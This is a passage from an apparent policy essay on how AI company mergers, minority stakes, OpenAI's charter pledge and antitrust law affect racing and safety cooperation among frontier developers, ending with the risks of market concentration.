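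It is much harder to tell whether the people who did the safety work moved, stayed or lost their jobs, because the companies' announcements named founders and engineers and hardly mentioned safety staff. Character.AI did become stricter. In November 2025, more than a year after the Google deal, it stopped letting under-18s hold open-ended conversations with its chatbots. But bereaved parents had sued it by then, and their lawsuits explain the change better than the deal does.

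Minority stakes, such as Microsoft's in OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's in Anthropic, have a different effect. They gave the developers money to keep racing, but they also made the investors less hostile to a rival's success. Google owned about 14% of Anthropic in early 2025. In the earlier two-team example of Armstrong's race, if the runner-up owned 14% of the leader and minded losing 14% less, the leader could raise its safety level from 0.20 to about 0.23, a small improvement.

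### What competition authorities examined

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority decided that Microsoft had in effect merged with Inflection by hiring its team and licensing its technology. Without such a ruling, similar deals could escape review because they leave the legal company in place. The authority cleared the deal in September 2024 because it didn't think Inflection was a strong enough competitor for its loss to harm customers. It also looked at Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic, and concluded that none qualified for investigation as a merger.

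In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) studied the same three partnerships. Its staff warned in January 2025 that the partnerships could affect other developers' access to computing power and talent. Reporters also learned that the FTC had asked Amazon about Adept and that the Justice Department was examining Google's deal with Character.AI. The Justice Department also held a workshop on competition in AI that covered investments in AI companies.

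These inquiries concerned prices, choice and access to supplies. Competition law gives an authority little reason to ask whether a merged company will test its models properly, so the authority could approve a deal that breaks up a good safety team or block one that would have eased a dangerous race.

### OpenAI's promise to step aside

A developer could also leave the race voluntarily. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI before OpenAI did, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. OpenAI would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

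In the models, keeping this promise would be better than an ordinary merger, because a rival would disappear and its resources would go to a developer chosen for its caution. But OpenAI would judge whether a competitor was cautious enough and close enough to success. The promise also applies only if the other project gets close first, so a company never has to act on it while it believes it is ahead, as each side easily can in a close race.

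It is unclear whether the promise still stands. Euronews (2026) reported that the principles OpenAI published in April 2026 no longer included it, but OpenAI's website still carried the original charter that August. Sam Altman wrote in April 2026 that AGI has a "ring of power" to it, and that the only solution was to share the technology broadly so that no one had the ring. Someone who holds this view would be reluctant to put OpenAI's resources behind a single leading developer, however careful.

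OpenAI's directors have a legal duty they could cite if they chose to step aside and help a safer rival, though it doesn't require them to do so. The duty is one of 20 concessions that the attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained when the company restructured. It obliges directors to consider only the company's mission, that AGI should benefit all of humanity, when they decide on safety and security. The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) regards it as the most important of the concessions.

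### Does antitrust law stop firms from cooperating on safety?

An agreement to stop competing with a rival is also what antitrust law exists to prevent. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists ways developers could work together. They could test one another's models, report accidents and near misses, share computing power for safety work, or agree to pause when a model crosses a danger threshold.

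Developers already cooperate on safety to some extent. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, and members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, have an arrangement for sharing safety information. None of them needed an exemption from competition law. Felstead worries that the possibility of a lawsuit may still deter companies from cooperating, even where they would win. Anthropic asked for official guidance in 2024, the same year the US authorities withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors.

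Agreeing to slow down is legally much riskier than sharing test results. American courts judge most cooperation between competitors by weighing its effects on competition, an approach called the rule of reason. They are far harsher on "naked" restraints, in which competitors simply agree to charge more or produce less. An agreement between rivals to delay releasing better models could look like a naked restraint.

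A safety motive may not make such an agreement legal. In 1978 the Supreme Court considered a professional society that forbade engineers to bid against one another on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings, but the court ruled that competitors can't defend a restraint by arguing that competition itself is harmful. An antitrust specialist cited this case in *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a survey of experts by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which is a business lobby. The specialist also warned against letting officials trade competition for other social goals.

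On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei called for a slowdown, four people who pay for AI chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026). They argue that the companies agreed to slow down and so made subscriptions less valuable. They don't object to a company slowing down by itself, which is how restraint begins in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

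Much of the plaintiffs' case relies on the approving replies that Altman, Musk and Hassabis posted on the day Amodei's essay appeared. Public approval of an essay is weak evidence of an agreement, especially because the companies hadn't settled what slowing down would mean, but even a weak case can frighten company lawyers.

The companies disagreed about how much protection they needed. Amodei asked for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", while Altman said OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption before starting work. Law360 reported that the request that reached Congress and regulators was for a broad exemption. *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) reports that Andrew Ferguson, the FTC chairman, had already said "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that wanted both new regulations and an antitrust exemption.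 He feared that the rules would keep new competitors out while the exemption let existing companies cooperate. Senator Hawley, who was sponsoring an AI safety bill, said there was "no world" in which he would agree to an exemption.

Most of the specialists in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce survey also opposed a waiver. One cited a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. But many wanted guidance, such as business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells companies in advance whether it would challenge a plan. In Miller's *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, a lawyer similarly argues that existing routes give companies more room to coordinate than the debate over a waiver suggests.

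Those routes probably suffice for joint tests and shared incident reports. They are less useful for a joint slowdown, because a business review letter commits only the Justice Department, and customers could still sue. A federal limit on the speed of development would avoid the problem, since companies that obey a law aren't conspiring with one another. Such a limit would also come closest to the common rule in Gan's model.

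Current law may favour merging, the more drastic remedy, over a temporary pause. Two developers that agreed to stop racing for six months would risk a lawsuit, but they could stop competing permanently if they merged and the authorities didn't object.

### Costs of concentration

If one company served all users, a single flaw could affect them all. Suppose three developers each have a third of all users and an independent 5% chance each year of releasing a model with a serious hidden fault. The chance that every user is affected in the same year is about 1 in 8,000. With a single developer with the same 5% risk, it is 1 in 20. The average number of people affected is the same in both cases, but when only a third of users have a faulty model, they can switch to another developer's model while everyone else carries on as usual. Having several developers protects people less if their models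 share the same flaws, as Choi and colleagues assume.

Competitors also find one another's mistakes. OpenAI and Anthropic could test each other's models only because they were separate companies. A safety researcher who quits in protest needs another employer. After a merger, outsiders have one fewer company whose tests and promises they can compare with those of the merged company.

The models are little help in deciding which firm should remain after a merger. Gan's firms are identical, so it doesn't matter which of them disappears. If real developers differ in how careful they are, a merger's effect on safety depends on the buyer, and the company with the most money to spend on rivals may not be the most careful. With only one firm left, the condition in his model reduces to V ≥ r, the same as under a common rule, but the firm would still have no reason to take harm to the public into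 account.

A sole developer of very capable AI could also become hard to control. A government that depended on its AI for defence or public services couldn't credibly threaten to switch suppliers, and would lose the AI if it shut the company down. Goldstein and Salib doubt that AI is a natural monopoly, but Korinek and Vipra, who studied the market for large AI models, see economies of scale that may concentrate it further and a risk that one company comes to dominate. Approving mergers for the sake of safety would add to that concentration. A merger would also be much harder to reverse than a speed limit, because the two companies' research teams, computers and customers would soon be hard to separate.
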